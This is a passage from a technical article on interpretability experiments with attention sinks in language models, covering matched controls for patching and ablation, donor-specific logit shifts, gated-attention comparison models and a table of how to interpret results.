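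When an intervention changes the hidden state, the control must change it by the same amount. *Before Attention Sinks Form* uses a binary search to set the strength of each edit according to how much it actually changes the hidden states, and compares the direction under study with matched random directions. Testing several strengths is better than testing one, because a sink can switch off abruptly. In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues lowered the single coordinate that triggers the massive activation at the first token. A test using only a small reduction would have missed the effect, because the token's share of attention in the next layer stayed near 89% until the coordinate reached −2.5, then fell to about 46% by −7.5.

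The best control repeats the intervention where the sink explanation predicts no effect. Ran-Milo and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-2's sink by swapping the processed position signals of the first two tokens. When they instead swapped the raw position vectors, which later layers do not rely on, the sink kept 99% of its attention, so the swapping itself did not disrupt the sink.

The counterpart for patching is a donor state unrelated to the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends patching unrelated states alongside the relevant ones. In the invented experiment, the researcher copies the state of a full stop from a recipe into the Eiffel Tower prompt. If this lowers accuracy as much as the full stop from the Colosseum prompt does, the drop could be due only to the loss of the original state. But if the recipe's full stop is not a sink,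 the patch also removes the sink, so the researcher has to choose donors whose norm and attention are similar to the original's.

### Does the output move towards the donor's answer?

A fall in accuracy cannot show what a state contains, since many different kinds of damage lower it. A stronger test asks whether the Colosseum's full stop makes the model more likely to answer "Rome". Because a disturbance that evens out the predictions raises every unlikely city, the researcher compares Rome with a set $C$ of cities that belong to neither prompt:

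$$\text{specific shift} = \Delta\ell_{\text{Rome}} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Delta\ell_c$$

Here $\Delta\ell_c$ is the change in a city's logit. If Rome's logit rises by 1.6 and those of the other cities rise by 0.1 on average, the specific shift is 1.5. If they all rise by 1.6, the specific shift is zero, even though Rome's logit has risen by the same amount. The researcher repeats the calculation with other donors and checks that each one raises its own city's logit more than those of the other cities. Transplants between filler positions in DeepSeek V3 at least partly pass a test of this kind.

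If the full stop also passes, and still passes with the attention weights fixed, it is both a sink and a carrier of information about the landmark.

Even a clear shift towards the donor's answer shows only that the later layers can use the inserted content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites an earlier finding that patching part of a state can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that does not normally carry the feature. Under mean ablation, the invented model loses 18 points when a typical full stop replaces the real one, which suggests that it normally uses something specific at that position. Without such a loss, the donor's content might have an effect only when a researcher inserts it.

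### Repeating the test in a model with weaker sinks

Some newer models let attention heads do nothing without attending to a sink token, so they are a useful comparison. If the hypothetical experiment still found a large effect at position zero in a model without a sink there, attention to the sink could not explain it.

The best-known design adds a gate that can shrink a head's output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), giving each head its own gate, which depends on the current token, greatly reduced attention to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that in this 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. When the heads shared one gate, activations also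 fell, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

To remove sinks, a gate has to depend on the current hidden state. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues found that gates based only on a token's position or embedding left strong sinks. With a gate based on the embedding, the sink rate was still 31.1% and the largest activation was 1,966. A model described as "gated" may therefore still have sinks.

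Other results are less encouraging:

- Rizwan and colleagues trained four models with about 1 million parameters, and gating did not reproduce the published reduction. They caution that mechanisms that work at scale may not appear in models this small.
- Su and colleagues found that gates in models with mixed attention layers made massive activations much smaller without eliminating them. The pattern remains in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates.
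- DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink parameter for unneeded attention, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that its first token can still receive substantial attention.
- Some vision transformers have extra tokens called registers, which absorb attention. Fesser and colleagues found that most of the sinks moved to the registers, where some did nothing and others broadcast a shared vector.

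Massive activations can still matter when they are small. In six models with mixed attention layers, Su and colleagues deleted only the four largest coordinates before each ordinary attention layer, and average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell by 21.9% to 63.6% relative to the intact models. A researcher who uses a gated model as a comparison has to measure its sinks first and repeat the mean ablation on it. Attention weights alone can overstate the first token's influence in a gated model, because the gate shrinks the head's output after the weights are applied.

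The ideal comparison uses two models with the same data, size and training, only one of which has the gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares such a pair using Pythia-410M and finds that the gated model has less concentrated attention and smaller massive activations. Even matched models may solve the task in different ways, so an effect's absence from the gated model is only supporting evidence that it is a sink effect.

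Switching off the sink in an ordinary model doesn't cleanly separate sink effects from computation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first feed-forward network's contribution at BOS in Llama 3 8B, and the sink rate stayed at zero in every layer. But the model had learned to work with a sink, so any loss of accuracy could come from the unfamiliar condition.

### From patterns of results to conclusions

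| Pattern of results | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Copying a state onto itself, or patching an identical prefix, changes the output | The code is wrong or the runs are not aligned, so the other results are unreliable |
| The effect disappears when all runs have the same BOS setting | The runs differed in their sinks or their token positions |
| Zeros do damage, but a matched mean and states from other inputs do not | The model needs a typical state at that position, not one specific to the input |
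| Damage disappears when attention weights stay fixed | The effect depends on changes in attention; at a BOS token this points to the sink, elsewhere it may be real routing |
| Zeroing the value does damage with fixed weights, but the average value does not | The position supplies a constant that the model relies on |
| Damage at an ordinary position disappears when the sinks get their original states back | The intervention damaged a sink, or the sink held a copy of the information |
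| Related and unrelated donors have the same effect, and no donor's answer gains more than the others | There is no evidence of task content, and general disruption is enough to explain the effect |
| Each donor raises its own answer more than other answers, with attention weights fixed | The position can carry content that later layers use |
| The same, and a matched mean also lowers accuracy | The model probably uses that content in normal operation, even if the position is also a sink |
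| The effect remains in a matched model with hardly any sink | Attention to a sink is unlikely to explain the effect in that model |
| No intervention has an effect | The task does not depend on that position alone, though other positions may hold the same information |
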